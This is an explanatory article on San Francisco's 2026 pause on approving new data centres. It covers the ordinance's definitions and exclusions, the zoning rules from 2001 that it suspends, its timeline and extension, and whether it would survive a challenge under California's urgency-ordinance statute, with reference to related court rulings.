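# San Francisco's October 2026 pause on new data centres

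## What did San Francisco decide in October 2026?

On 6 October 2026 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors, the city's 11-member legislature, voted 11 to 0 to stop approving new data centres for 45 days. The pause applies citywide and also covers work that would expand an existing data centre or raise its capacity. Mayor Daniel Lurie signed the measure, Ordinance No. 215-26, on 16 October, and it took effect that day. Legal 500's *Pause Or Playbook?* (2026), a legal briefing for developers, sets out the terms in detail.

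The supervisors wanted time to study how data centres affect the city's power, water, air and neighbourhoods before writing permanent rules. On 17 November the Board voted unanimously to extend the original 45-day pause by 10 months and 15 days, after a first report from the city's planners left basic questions unanswered (Maxwell, 2026, *SF Extends Data Center Moratorium, Citing Gaps in Environmental Impact Report*). The pause does not affect data centres already in operation.

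### What a data centre is

A data centre is a building, or part of one, that houses computers mainly to store, process or distribute data, along with their power supply and cooling. The Anchorage Assembly's *AO No. 2026-27* (2026), an Alaskan zoning ordinance, covers servers that work for one enterprise or many, and lists internet storage and artificial intelligence among their uses. A data centre site can also include separate supporting structures. One application on file with the City of San José, south of San Francisco, is for two four-storey data centre buildings totalling about 630,000 square feet, plus three water storage tanks, two utility buildings and a private electrical substation.

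Data centres can differ enormously. San Francisco's older ones grew out of the telephone network and the early internet. They mainly connected networks to one another, which made a city location valuable. In a 2001 resolution, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors grouped telecommunication switching equipment, data processing centres and internet server centres as "internet services exchanges". Planners estimated at the time that the existing and planned exchanges came to 2 million leasable square feet. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that city officials were struggling to work out how many there were and how much power they used; the Planning Department knew of at least 16 in operation.

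The owner of a colocation site rents space, power and cooling to many customers, who install their own machines. Digital Realty, a colocation company, operates 200 Paul Avenue in the southeastern neighbourhood of Bayview-Hunters Point. One building can hold several data centres. CBS News' *San Francisco supervisor seeks moratorium on new data centers* counted five private ones inside the large, unmarked buildings at 200 and 400 Paul Avenue. Both addresses appeared in the 2001 resolution.

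Most of the recent headlines are about hyperscale data centres, which usually draw a hundred megawatts or more and which companies often build for AI. Vantage Data Centers planned a 500-megawatt one in Aurora, Colorado, in a two-storey building of 1.5 million square feet on 108 acres. It abandoned the plan in November 2026, according to OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback* (2026). That autumn, a San Diego developer suggested building a 400-megawatt data centre, which would have been the largest in California, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council unanimously passes moratorium on data centers* (2026).

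No San Francisco project with a reported size comes close to that. Mission Local (2026) reported that NOVVA opened the nine-megawatt first phase of its data centre at 400 Paul Avenue in summer 2026 and planned to reach 36 megawatts. A proposal in Dogpatch, a former industrial district on the bay, was for 49.5 megawatts, according to iXBT's *Сан-Франциско — родина ИИ — запретил новые дата-центры* (2026), a Russian report on the vote. The pause holds up both projects because the supervisors set no minimum size.

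### Megawatts, cooling and backup power

A megawatt is one million watts. The industry prefers to measure a data centre's size by the megawatts it can draw at any one moment, rather than by floor area, because two buildings with the same floor area can need very different amounts of power. San Francisco planners estimate that a 50-megawatt data centre could use as much electricity as 25,000 homes, or 500 homes per megawatt (Maxwell, 2026, *SF to Consider Extending Data Center Moratorium as Oakland Approves 10-Month Extension*). At that rate, NOVVA's present nine megawatts would supply about 4,500 homes, and the 36 it planned would supply 18,000.

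These conversions are rough because they depend on assumptions about household electricity use. Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* describes 369 megawatts as enough for approximately 300,000 homes, or about 800 homes per megawatt.

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so data centres must cool their servers for as long as they run to keep them from overheating. Some cooling systems evaporate water and need a steady supply to replace it, while closed-loop systems recirculate the same liquid. A city commission in Fort Worth, Texas, recommended requiring closed-loop, non-evaporative cooling to save water, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*. However, cooling without evaporation often uses more electricity.

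Customers also expect the machines to keep running through a power cut. Batteries typically cover the first moments, then backup generators, usually diesel, run until the grid returns. Operators have to run the generators regularly to check that they start, so some exhaust and noise reach the neighbours even in a year without a blackout. The City of Hayward's *Data Center Development Applications* lists 76.6 megawatts of backup generation for a data centre campus under construction in Hayward, across the bay from San Francisco. That is about twice the full power that NOVVA planned for Paul Avenue.

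### Who decides in San Francisco

San Francisco is both a city and a county, and the Board of Supervisors is the legislature of both. That is why Hughes (2026), in *San Francisco passes temporary moratorium on data centers as permanent rules eyed*, could call San Francisco the first Bay Area county to enact such a pause. The board has 11 members, each representing one district. The *Board of Supervisors Meeting Minutes* (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, 2026) for 14 July list them as Chan, Chen, Dorsey, Fielder, Mahmood, Mandelman, Melgar, Sauter, Sherrill, Walton and Wong, with Mandelman as president. Shamann Walton, who proposed the pause, represents District 10 in the southeast, which includes Bayview-Hunters Point and Dogpatch.

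After the Board passes an ordinance, the mayor can sign it, return it unsigned, let ten days pass without acting, or veto it. It becomes law unless the mayor vetoes it, and the Board can override a veto.

The Planning Department's professional staff study proposals for individual buildings, write reports and make recommendations. The Planning Commission, an appointed panel, holds public hearings and votes. Before the pause, a data centre needed a conditional use authorization, which is the Commission's case-by-case permission for a use that zoning does not allow automatically. In 2013, for example, the owner of 200 Paul Avenue wanted to alter about 16,000 square feet of the building, remove 11 parking spaces and construct a service yard. Staff recommended approval with conditions in the San Francisco Planning Department's *Executive Summary Conditional Use* (2013) and sent the case to the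 Commission for a hearing a week later.

A project that needs new zoning also needs the Board's approval. When the property company Prologis sought to build a 1.6-million-square-foot industrial complex in the Bayview, the Commission approved the environmental review and recommended a special zoning district. Prologis still could not break ground until the Board approved the final plan, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Massive industrial project on city’s south side gets thumbs-up from SF planners* (2025). The Commission applies the zoning rules that the Board makes. Because the pause is a temporary zoning rule, the Commission cannot authorize a data centre covered by it while it lasts, regardless of the application's merits.

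### The order of events

- **Summer 2026.** Two sites in and beside the southeast of the city cause worry. A company called Global Stack proposes a 10-megawatt data centre at the Cow Palace, an arena just over the city line in Daly City, and The Frisc, a local news site, follows the growing argument about it. NOVVA switches on its first nine megawatts at 400 Paul Avenue. Developers also look at the closed SF Centre shopping mall downtown and at Dogpatch, according to World Journal's *金山新建資料中心禁令延長至1年 對AI產業嚴厲打擊*, a Chinese-language report that draws on the San Francisco Chronicle.
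- **10 September.** Walton's plan for a 45-day pause becomes public.
- **14 September.** Walton presents the plan at a press conference outside City Hall.
- **15 September.** Walton introduces the ordinance at the Board. Connie Chan, Jackie Fielder and Chyanne Chen co-sponsor it, as KALW's *San Francisco pushing back on data centers* (2026) notes.
- **6 October.** The Board passes the ordinance, 11 to 0. Oakland's city council approves a 45-day pause of its own on the same day, an overlap that CBS News' *San Francisco, Oakland approve 45-day moratoriums on data centers* covers.
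- **16 October.** Lurie signs the ordinance and the pause begins.
- **Week of 9 November.** The Planning Department publishes its report, which KALW's *Bay Area cities extend or pass new moratoriums on data centers* (2026) mentions among that week's events. The ordinance had given the department 25 days from enactment, which put the deadline at 10 November.
- **16 November.** The Board's Land Use and Transportation Committee recommends an extension.
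- **17 November.** The full Board votes unanimously for another 10 months and 15 days.
- **23 November.** Lurie signs the extension, according to Focal News' *San Francisco Extends Data Center Moratorium to September 2027* (2026), a report from a small local outlet.

The Board voted in October, three weeks after the proposal came before it. *S.F. supervisors vote to extend pause on data centers for 10 months* (Newman, 2026) dates Walton's introduction of the legislation later, to October, as does Maxwell.

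### When the pause began and when it ends

Several outlets made a more common mistake, reporting that the pause took effect on the day of the vote. 24ur's Slovenian report *V centru razcveta umetne inteligence prepovedali nove podatkovne centre*, which relies on Bloomberg for the vote, says the pause began at once. iXBT told Russian readers the same on 8 October, before Lurie had signed anything.

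The Board passed the pause as an urgency ordinance, a local law that skips the usual waiting period after enactment because lawmakers find an immediate threat to the public. KTVU's *SF approves 45-day data center moratorium* reports that the supervisors declared such a threat to public health, safety and welfare. The mayor still has a part in enacting an urgency ordinance. According to Legal 500, the Board passed this one on first reading on 6 October, and its text made it effective immediately upon enactment. Lurie's signature enacted it on 16 October.

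The ten days between the vote and the signature probably made little difference to any building. A new data centre needed a public hearing before the Planning Commission, which is hard to arrange in ten days, and the Planning Department's November report found no applications pending, according to World Journal. The 45-day period would have ended on 20 November if counted from the vote, but counted from the signature it ended on 30 November.

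Focal News puts the end of the pause in September 2027, but an extension of 10 months and 15 days would run into October. It would end on 2 October 2027 if counted from the Board's vote on 17 November 2026, or on 15 October if counted from the end of the original 45 days. The Board can end the pause sooner by adopting permanent rules.

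## What does the pause forbid, and what does it allow?

The pause bars San Francisco officials from granting any approval or authorization for a new or enlarged data centre. Operators can still do work that needs no permission from the city.

The San Francisco Planning Department's *Planning Code Changes and Interim Controls* lists the ordinance as an interim zoning control. The city does not write such controls into the Planning Code, its zoning law, but they have the full force of law until they expire or the Board ends them.

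### What counts as a data centre

The supervisors took their definition of a data centre from Senate Bill 887, a 2026 California bill on environmental review. As Legal 500 quotes it, a data centre is "a facility, or part of a facility, that houses computing infrastructure" with the "primary purpose" of processing, storing or distributing electronic data. The infrastructure includes processors, servers, storage devices and networking equipment, along with their power and cooling systems.

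The definition includes parts of facilities, so one floor of an office tower can be a data centre even if the other floors are offices. On its own, the definition would cover almost every server room in the city, since a server room is part of a building and its main purpose is to handle data. The supervisors therefore needed an exclusion for ordinary offices.

A "facility" can be a property, plant, building, structure or piece of stationary equipment. It can also cover several properties with a common owner or controller, if they touch or only a public road or right-of-way separates them. Two server halls on opposite sides of a street are therefore one facility if the same company owns both. The buildings at 200 and 400 Paul Avenue also face each other across a street, but different companies operate them.

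A clause like this usually stops developers from splitting a large project into small ones to stay under a size limit. San Francisco's pause has no size limit, in megawatts or square feet. Mission Local notes that a national moratorium proposed by Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would apply only above 20 megawatts, and San José's draft standards start at the same figure. Walton defended the pause's wider reach at his September press conference. CBS News quotes him as saying that the city did not know the effects of any data centre, "regardless of the footprint, regardless of the size."

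The pause covers the small telecom and colocation sites that have stood in San Francisco for decades with little controversy. The Frisc describes one at 274 Brannan Street that began as a railway storage building and became a telephone switching site in the 1980s. Its owner cannot get approval to enlarge it during the pause.

The state bill once defined data centres more narrowly. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes them as "large-scale energy consumers" that need uninterruptible electricity, and lists several kinds of facility that would not count. Legislators had dropped the reference to scale by the end of June, when the law firm Manatt called the new definition very broad. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 11 and the Senate by 30 to 8, both on 31 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB887* (2026). *SB 887* (2026), from the bill tracker GovBuddy, lists it as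 signed.

The same wording has a much harsher effect in San Francisco's definition of a data centre than in the state's. A small data centre that falls under the city's definition cannot get a permit at all, while one that falls under the state's has to go through a review. The state law, SB 887, stops data centres from using categorical exemptions, which let routine kinds of project skip study under the California Environmental Quality Act. Manatt's *SB 887 Would Curb CEQA Exemptions for Data Centers and Expedite Litigation* explains that it also offers faster court review to projects that meet strict environmental and labour standards.

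### The two exclusions

San Francisco narrowed the definition by adding two exclusions that SB 887 lacks. The first covers data centres that are accessory uses, meaning minor uses that serve a property's main use. The supervisors found that server rooms, network closets and on-premises equipment rooms differ from large data centres in size, power demand and function. In their view, the city should not regulate these rooms like facilities that house computing capacity for outside customers.

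The definition has no test of size or of whose data the machines handle. World Journal's *耗電又耗水 舊金山暫停批准新建資料中心45天*, a Chinese-language report on the vote, describes a narrower pause. It says that the Board's amendment aimed the pause mainly at large data centres that handle outside customers' data, and that companies' servers for their own operations are unaffected. The supervisors may well have intended that, but as worded, the pause would apply to an AI company that leased a whole warehouse to train its own models. Even with no outside customers, computing would be the building's main use, not accessory to another use. The company could still cite the supervisors' finding in its favour.

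The second exclusion is for repair and maintenance of an existing data centre, as long as the work "does not increase the size or capacity" of the facility. Capacity could mean the electricity a site can draw or the amount of computing it can do. An operator who replaces old servers with newer ones may get far more computing from the same supply of electricity, which would increase capacity only in the second sense.

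### The rules that the pause suspends

Before October, the city reviewed data centres as Internet Service Exchanges. San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Planning Code* (2016), an ordinance mainly about wireless antennas, defines these as any location with switching equipment that connects customers, computer systems that provide data processing services, or a group of network servers. An AI data centre fits this definition because it contains a group of network servers, though World Journal reports that Walton complained the code did not clearly define a data centre.

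When a developer sought a conditional use authorization, the commissioners first applied the test that the San Francisco Planning Code sets for every conditional use. The project had to be necessary or desirable for the neighbourhood and compatible with it, it could not harm people or property nearby, and it had to fit the city's plans and the purpose of the zoning district. For an Internet Service Exchange they also had to find that:

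- the project was unlikely to crowd out other services that the neighbourhood needed;
- the building's design respected the scale of the blocks around it, especially any housing;
- screens hid the equipment on the roof;
- the backup power system would comply with all air pollution rules;
- fixed equipment would stay within the city's noise limits;
- the building's design kept energy use to a minimum;
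- the developer had studied on-site power, such as fuel cells, and would use it where feasible;
- the developer had disclosed the building's design capacity and expected power use.

If the facts supported these findings, the Commission had to approve the project, though it could attach conditions. The operator then had to report every year on its energy and fuel use, the number of diesel generators, and the hours they ran, including for tests.

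None of the eight findings mentions water. The findings on electricity require efficient design and disclosure, but they do not limit how much power a site may draw or address whether the grid can supply it.

A small site went through this process in 2013. San Francisco Planning Commission's *Planning Commission Motion No. 18921* (2013) authorized a company to put about 10,000 square feet of Internet Service Exchange in an existing two-storey building at 435–437 Potrero Avenue. Neighbours appealed to the Board of Supervisors over noise and generator pollution. SocketSite's *Neighbors’ Opposition To ISE On Potrero Avenue Iced By Supes* reported that the Board rejected the appeal. The building had housed an exchange from 2000 to 2010 without a formal complaint, and the owner planned little exterior work beyond extra roof screening.

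### Server buildings and the energy crisis of 2001

Until 2001 the Planning Code had no category for buildings full of servers. The city's zoning administrator treated them as utility installations, which the code allowed in many commercial and industrial zones without a conditional use hearing. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Interim Zoning Requiring Conditional Use Authorization for Internet Services Exchanges* (2001) records that, as a result, over 1.7 million gross square feet of these buildings were under construction, had received permits within the past year or were awaiting approval. Most were in the southeast, and the supervisors feared that they would displace manufacturers, distributors and repair shops from the little industrial land the city had left.

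California was also in the middle of an electricity crisis. The city's Department of Environment assumed that exchanges drew an average of 50 watts per square foot. At that rate, 2 million square feet of equipment would draw over 100 megawatts at its peak, about a tenth of San Francisco's peak demand at the time and as much as all the city government's operations. The supervisors also worried about diesel exhaust, because operators typically tested their backup generators every week.

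On 21 May 2001 the Board adopted interim controls by 9 votes to 0, with two members absent. Unlike the 2026 pause, they still allowed approvals, but for up to six months each new exchange in the affected zones would need a conditional use authorization. The controls did not apply to land under the Port of San Francisco's jurisdiction or in certain redevelopment areas.

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance to classify and regulate Internet Services Exchange* (2001) then set permanent rules. The supervisors objected to six-storey exchanges beside single-family houses, and to buildings with heavy security and few workers. They said an exchange could use up to ten times as much power as ordinary office space, compared with three times in the May resolution. The permanent rules also required the Commission to find that a project met the extra criteria, whereas the interim controls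 had only required it to consider how far the project met them.

The supervisors of 2001 had already raised concerns about power, diesel, noise and the concentration of sites in the southeast. Their successors said the rules were more than 20 years old and wanted to revisit them "in the context of the current AI revolution," as quoted by Legal 500. The change in scale since 2001 partly supports their argument. The 500-megawatt data centre that Vantage planned in Aurora works out at about 333 watts per square foot, nearly seven times the average that San Francisco assumed in 2001.

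The old rules required every exchange approved under them to report annually on its energy and generators. Yet the planners' November report described incomplete knowledge of existing sites and some unresolved questions about compliance, according to World Journal. Exchanges that opened before the rules did not go through that approval, which may explain part of the gap. Poor enforcement may explain some of the rest, and new rules alone would not fix that.

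### Five test cases

An AI company can normally have a server room in its own office. The room is an accessory use because it serves the company's main business and takes up a small part of the property. Accessory uses have limits, however. In the 2001 ordinance, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors counted an exchange as accessory only if it occupied no more than 25,000 square feet and used no more than two megawatts of backup generators.

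If that cap still applies, it restricts AI less than it appears to, because it limits generators and floor area but not electricity. A company can often stop training a model during a blackout and resume later, so it may not need backup power for most of its machines. At the density planned in Aurora, 25,000 square feet of servers would draw about eight megawatts, nearly as much as the first phase at 400 Paul Avenue. City planners might well refuse to call that a minor use. It is also unclear how the rules treat a company that runs a public chatbot from its office servers, because those machines both support its own business and process outside customers' data.

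A small computing cluster rented to outside customers almost certainly falls under the pause. Its small size does not exempt it, and the supervisors contrasted renting out computing capacity with running ordinary server rooms. An office that uses its machines by day and rents out the spare capacity at night is harder to classify. Oakland expressly forbids operators from running a server room for purposes unrelated to a building's main use. In San Francisco, planners would have to judge whether the room was still "incidental and subordinate" to the office, the test for accessory uses in the 2001 ordinance.

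The pause blocks power upgrades at existing data centres. Legal 500 advises developers that capacity upgrades are not exempt, and Walton said the same when he announced the plan. Before the pause, the 2001 ordinance treated any increase in a building's electrical service that required a building permit as a significant change, so the operator had to apply for a new conditional use authorization, which involved a hearing. During the pause, the city refuses these upgrades without a hearing.

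How the pause affects upgrades the city approved earlier is less certain. An operator who still needs a building or electrical permit for a later phase would be asking for a new approval, which officials cannot give, but an operator who already holds every permit needs no further approval. It is also unclear whether an operator may install more efficient cooling and use the electricity saved to run more servers, since this increases the site's computing capacity without enlarging its grid connection.

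Replacing a worn-out generator with one of the same power should be allowed as repair and maintenance. The owner may also need a permit from the regional air district, which the pause does not bind. A larger replacement is less likely to be allowed, especially if the extra backup would let the operator run more servers. Additional generators are even harder to describe as repair. The 2013 application for 200 Paul Avenue included a service yard with 18 diesel generators behind an acoustic wall about 26 feet high, according to the San Francisco Planning Department. The generators were to back up an existing data centre, but the owner was adding equipment and altering the building, so a similar application would probably fail today.

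The pause does not cover data centres outside San Francisco, because the city's zoning stops at its border. The Board therefore cannot block the 10-megawatt data centre proposed at the Cow Palace, even though the arena adjoins Walton's district. The only unclear case is a project outside the city that needs a city permit, such as one to lay a cable under a San Francisco street. The pause bars any approval or authorization for a data centre, and the city might have to decide whether a street permit counts as one.

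## Is the pause lawful, and how long can it last?

San Francisco can keep the pause until October 2028 at the latest, if nine of its 11 supervisors vote for one more extension. A court could end it sooner. California lets a city halt a land use at once only if there is a "current and immediate threat", and in two rulings, appeal judges have interpreted this to mean that officials are about to approve something. There is little sign that any data centre in San Francisco was that close to approval when the Board voted.

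### What Section 65858 requires

A city normally has to give public notice and hold hearings before it changes its zoning. A developer who hears that stricter rules are coming can use that time to get a permit under the old ones. Section 65858 of the California Government Code lets a local legislature ban the land use first and work out the new rules afterwards. It covers counties, cities and any combined "city and county", which in California means San Francisco. The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, sets these conditions:

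1. The banned use may conflict with a plan or zoning proposal that the city is studying or intends to study within a reasonable time.
2. Four-fifths of the legislature vote for the ordinance, and again for each extension.
3. The ordinance contains findings that there is a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare, and that granting more permits would result in that threat.
4. The ordinance expires after 45 days unless the legislature extends it, after public notice and a hearing.
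5. Ten days before each expiry, the legislature issues a written report on what it has done about the problem.
6. The legislature may extend the ordinance no more than twice. After that it can adopt a new one for the same land only in response to a different event or set of circumstances.

San Francisco easily meets the first condition, because a city only has to intend to study new rules. A city can extend a halt to apartment building only if it has substantial evidence of a specific harm to health or safety and no feasible alternative, but these requirements don't apply to data centres.

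The supervisors wrote the reporting duty into the ordinance. According to Legal 500, the Board had to hear the Planning Department's report and act on it within 35 days of the pause taking effect. That deadline was 20 November, ten days before the pause would have expired. Section 65858 requires only a description of the measures taken so far, so a city can comply even if it has not yet solved the problem.

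### Nine votes out of 11

An urgency ordinance under Section 65858 needs a four-fifths vote, which means nine of San Francisco's 11 supervisors, compared with six for an ordinary ordinance. Any three supervisors can therefore block a moratorium even if the other eight support it.

In 2015, supervisors proposed a 45-day halt to market-rate housing in the Mission District, a largely Latino neighbourhood where rents were rising fast. UrbanTurf's *San Francisco Considers Moratorium on Market Rate Development* reports that seven supervisors voted for the halt and four against. Seven votes would have passed an ordinary law, but the halt needed nine. Some opponents argued that it would delay money for affordable housing and so hurt the people it was meant to protect. Supporters then tried to put the halt on the ballot, which required 9,400 signatures.

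Six weeks after the vote, a Board committee approved more limited zoning rules to protect small businesses on 24th Street in the Mission (Redmond, 2015, *Modest controls for 24th Street pass*). Scott Wiener, the strongest opponent of the housing moratorium, also voted against these rules, but the mayor supported them.

The threshold did not affect either of the 2026 votes on data centres, because both were unanimous. It could matter in 2027, when the Board will decide whether to extend the pause again. The Board will be partly new by then, because the even-numbered districts, including Walton's, elected supervisors in November 2026.

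### Counting the days

Counted from the mayor's signature on 16 October 2026, with each period following the last, the longest possible pause runs as follows:

| Period | Length | Ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First pause | 45 days | 30 November 2026 |
| First extension, passed in November | 10 months and 15 days | 15 October 2027 |
| Second extension, if the Board passes one | 1 year | 15 October 2028 |

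The first two periods add up to a year, and the second extension would add another. KALW reported the total in September as "about two years", and Procopio, a law firm, gives the same total for data centre moratoria under Section 65858. Mission Local's figure of 22 months and 15 days covers the two extensions but not the first 45 days.

A city can also take the whole 22 months and 15 days in one extension, if it gave public notice and held a hearing before adopting the first 45 days. Morgan Hill, south of San José, extended its moratorium by about 22 months in October, according to Gilroy Dispatch's *City Council extends Gilroy’s moratorium on data centers*. San Francisco's supervisors chose the shorter extension, so they will have to hold another hearing and get nine votes again to use the second year.

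Two news reports misstated how long the Board can extend the pause. In September, CBS News reported that Walton said the Board could extend it by up to 220 days. That number is not in the statute and may be a mistake for 22 months. The first extension alone lasts 319 days, and the two together would last 685. In November, World Journal wrote that the Board might add another two years, but it can add at most one.

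The end date of the current extension is less clear, because Section 65858 does not say whether an extension starts on the day of the vote or when the previous period runs out. California cities do it both ways. Gilroy's council voted on 19 October and counts its 10 months and 15 days from then, to 3 September 2027, so it loses the rest of its first 45 days. Oakland voted on 10 November and gets a full year, to October 2027, according to KTVU's *Oakland extends data center moratorium for one year*, so it must be counting from the end of its first period. Santa Ana, in Southern California, also used its full allowance. The City of Santa Ana's *Ten-Day Report Describing Measures Taken to Alleviate the Condition* (2024) says the city adopted a moratorium on industrial uses on 16 April 2024, and city documents on the last extension put its end at 16 April 2026, exactly two years later.

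World Journal says San Francisco's pause now lasts one year, which suggests that Oakland's method applies and the pause ends on 15 October 2027. Focal News's September date may come from adding the ten months but not the 15 days.

An opponent could also argue that the pause expired before the city extended it. The statute counts the first 45 days from the ordinance's "date of adoption". If that was 6 October, when the Board voted, the pause expired on 20 November, three days before Mayor Lurie signed the extension. This argument only works if a court dates the first ordinance by the Board's vote and the second by the mayor's signature. The extension came three days before the expiry if the court dates both by the vote, and a week before if it dates both by the signature.

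### Is the threat immediate?

The weakest part of San Francisco's legal position is its finding of a threat. A city cannot satisfy Section 65858 just by repeating the statute's words. The California Attorney General (2023) warned in a letter about housing that an urgency ordinance without the required showing is invalid as a matter of law.

The leading case concerns a ban on new charter schools in Huntington Park, a city in Los Angeles County with about 59,000 people and 20 schools in 3.1 square miles. The city council imposed the ban for 45 days in September 2016 and extended it a month later by 10 months and 15 days. The council found that existing schools already caused traffic and noise, that the city's code had no development standards for charter schools, and that the city had received "numerous inquiries and requests" about opening more. The city planner told the council that there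 had been at least five inquiries and several serious meetings in the past year, but the record contained no applications.

In *California Charter Schools Association v. City of Huntington Park* (2019), the California Court of Appeal reversed a trial court ruling that had upheld the city's ban on new charter schools. The judges accepted all the city's facts as true, but held that inquiries, requests and meetings, however many, could not amount to a current and immediate threat because none gave anyone a right to open a school. A charter school needed a conditional use permit, which the city could refuse.

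The judges relied on an earlier ruling, *Building Industry Legal Defense Foundation v. Superior Court* (1999). In that case, a developer had applied to build a subdivision in San Juan Capistrano, and the city responded by suspending the processing of applications on certain lots while it reviewed its general plan. The court found that Section 65858 allows a city to prohibit uses of land, but the city had changed how it processed applications. The court called this "a backdoor method to modify the rules", according to CP&DR, a planning newsletter. The city had also failed to show an immediate threat. Processing an application only starts a review that may end in refusal, so the court limited urgency ordinances to cases where an approval is imminent.

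According to a lawyers' analysis on JD Supra, case law requires a city to keep accepting and processing applications during a moratorium. San Francisco's pause is consistent with that reading. It forbids approvals, but nothing in its reported terms stops planners from accepting and reviewing applications. Gilroy's moratorium, by contrast, bars the city from accepting or processing them, and so does the one that Fairfield, northeast of San Francisco, adopted in November, according to KALW.

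The second fault is harder to avoid because San Francisco's facts look a lot like Huntington Park's. San Francisco also required case-by-case permission for a new data centre, and developers had shown interest, but the planners found no applications pending in November. The supervisors' complaint about outdated rules is unlikely to help, since Huntington Park's council made much the same complaint about its own code and still lost.

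The extension may be more open to legal challenge than the original pause. Section 65858 requires the supervisors to make the findings again for an extension, and by 17 November their own planners had told them that no one was waiting for a permit. Walton answered that this was no reason to let the pause lapse. That makes sense as policy, since it is easier to write rules before developers have money at stake. Under the 2019 ruling, however, a lack of applications is nearly enough to defeat the claim of urgency.

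Local governments have won in court when an approval was imminent. In *Crown Motors v. City of Redding* (1991), a use permit would have taken effect within 30 days if the city had not intervened. In a 1997 case from Sutter County, an ordinance stopped a development agreement from giving the developer a permanent right to build.

The 1999 and 2019 rulings are published opinions, so they bind the trial court in San Francisco. The appeal court that covers San Francisco could disagree with them because they came from other appellate districts, but the city would probably have to lose at trial before it could ask that court to do so.

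### The ruling against Imperial County

A data centre moratorium has already failed this test. Imperial County, a farming region on the Mexican border, adopted a 45-day moratorium in June 2026 after months of protest against one very large project. KPBS's *After months of public pressure, Imperial County passes temporary moratorium* (2026) reported that the project might use about 750,000 gallons of water a day and more power than the whole county used in 2024. In July the supervisors extended the moratorium to mid-2027, and the developer, Sebastian Rucci, sued.

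Judge Jeffrey Jones of the county's Superior Court sided with Rucci in a tentative decision in August. Jones wrote that the county's findings "do not identify the nature of the adverse effect", according to KPBS's *Judge poised to strike down Imperial County's data center moratorium* (2026). The findings described concerns and a possible conflict with rules that the county was still studying, and Jones held that this was not an immediate threat. *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* (Dodd, 2026) reported the final ruling on 22 September, two weeks before San Francisco's vote.

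The court then issued a peremptory writ of mandate, an order that compels a public body to do its legal duty. On 6 October, the day San Francisco's supervisors passed their pause, Imperial County's supervisors repealed both their ordinances, as El Imparcial's *Tribunal ordena al Condado Imperial retirar moratoria para centros de datos* (2026) reported. The county's ordinary zoning and permit rules still applied, so the repeal did not give any data centre permission to build. If a court struck down San Francisco's pause, the Planning Commission would likewise resume conditional use hearings under the 2001 rules.

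At the same meeting the county adopted a new moratorium backed by more evidence. KPBS's *Two Imperial County supervisors press for special election on data centers* reports that county lawyers cited several other data centre applications pending in one part of the county, new federal guidelines on managing the Colorado River, and a recent court ruling about Rucci's project. In that ruling another judge, Brooks Anderholt, found that the county had acted unlawfully when it approved a merger of lots for the project without first studying its environmental effects, according to KPBS's *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review* (2026).

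Jones's ruling does not bind judges in San Francisco, since a trial court's decision sets no precedent. The San Francisco Chronicle reported in August that the case was unlikely to have far-reaching effects, according to KPBS. The ruling still shows how a judge may read findings about data centres, and that a developer can get an answer in about three months. The charter school case took more than two and a half years to reach an appeal ruling, and the ban had expired by then. Imperial County also had a much stronger claim to urgency than San Francisco, because it had an actual project before it. The county's problem was partly poor drafting, which it could try to fix in a new ordinance, but better drafting would not make up for San Francisco's lack of applications.

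### The city's best reply

San Francisco's lawyers could begin by arguing that courts defer to legislatures. If an ordinance recites facts that could reasonably amount to an urgency, judges do not check whether those facts are true. The judges in the Huntington Park case repeated this rule, but then decided for themselves whether the facts were enough to show an urgency.

The city would then need a fact that Huntington Park lacked, and the best candidate is NOVVA's unfinished data centre at 400 Paul Avenue. The city could argue that the threat came from an expansion already under way rather than a hypothetical newcomer. If NOVVA needed only routine permits for its next phase, an approval might have been weeks away, as it was in Redding. The planners found that no applications were pending, which weakens this argument, but their finding may not settle the question because a separate city department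 issues building permits.

The lawyers could also point out that San Francisco's Planning Commission had to approve any data centre that met the Planning Code's criteria, whereas Huntington Park's council was free to refuse a school. A developer who applied in October might therefore have won an approval the city did not want to give.

This is a good argument for changing the rules, but a weaker one for doing so urgently. An application takes time to reach a hearing, and Walton's ordinance went from introduction to signature in 31 days, so the Board could have waited for a serious application and still acted before the Commission voted. A project close to approval might even make the pause easier to defend legally, because the supervisors could then point to an immediate threat, which they now have trouble showing.

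### San Francisco's own interim controls

The city also has its own power under Section 306.7 of the San Francisco Planning Code, which might have suited the purpose better. The section lets the Board or the Planning Commission impose interim zoning controls by resolution. While the controls last, no city department may approve a permit that conflicts with them. The code's listed purposes include controlling uses that harm open space, traffic or public transport.

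The supervisors used this power in 2025 for certain laboratories that work outdoors in one of the city's industrial districts. In that resolution, they wrote that the aim of interim controls was to allow time to complete a planning study and adopt suitable legislation, which is almost exactly what Walton wanted for data centres. The laboratory controls were to last 18 months, longer than the first pause and its extension combined.

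If a judge struck down the pause, the Board could try to replace it with a resolution under Section 306.7. An opponent would argue that Section 65858 expressly covers charter cities, which have more freedom than other cities to run their own affairs, and that San Francisco cannot avoid the state's requirement of an immediate threat by renaming its moratorium. The city would have a stronger case if it used Section 306.7 as it did in 2001, when it required extra review for server buildings but did not ban them.

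### Permits already granted

The pause stops new approvals but does not cancel existing ones. Under California law, a permit holder who has relied on the permit, for instance by spending money on construction, gains a vested right to finish the project even if the rules change. According to the Huntington Park opinion, a conditional use permit becomes such a property right once the holder has acted on it, and a city cannot then revoke it without due process. Applying for a permit, or buying land in the hope of getting one, does not create this right.

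Public concern about an Amazon Web Services data centre led to Gilroy's moratorium, but the moratorium does not affect that project. The city had approved it in 2025, and the company was already building it.

In San Francisco, the question matters most for the 27 megawatts that NOVVA planned to add at Paul Avenue. A general approval of the project may not protect this expansion if a later phase still needs a building permit, because California courts usually look for substantial work done under a permit for that particular construction.

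### Land beyond the city's control

San Francisco has little zoning power over some land within its borders. The federal government owns the Presidio, a former army base that is now a park, and the Navy still holds much of the former shipyard at Hunters Point, beside the Bayview. The University of California, which has several campuses in the city, is mostly exempt from local zoning when it builds for its own educational purposes, so it could build a research computing centre during the pause.

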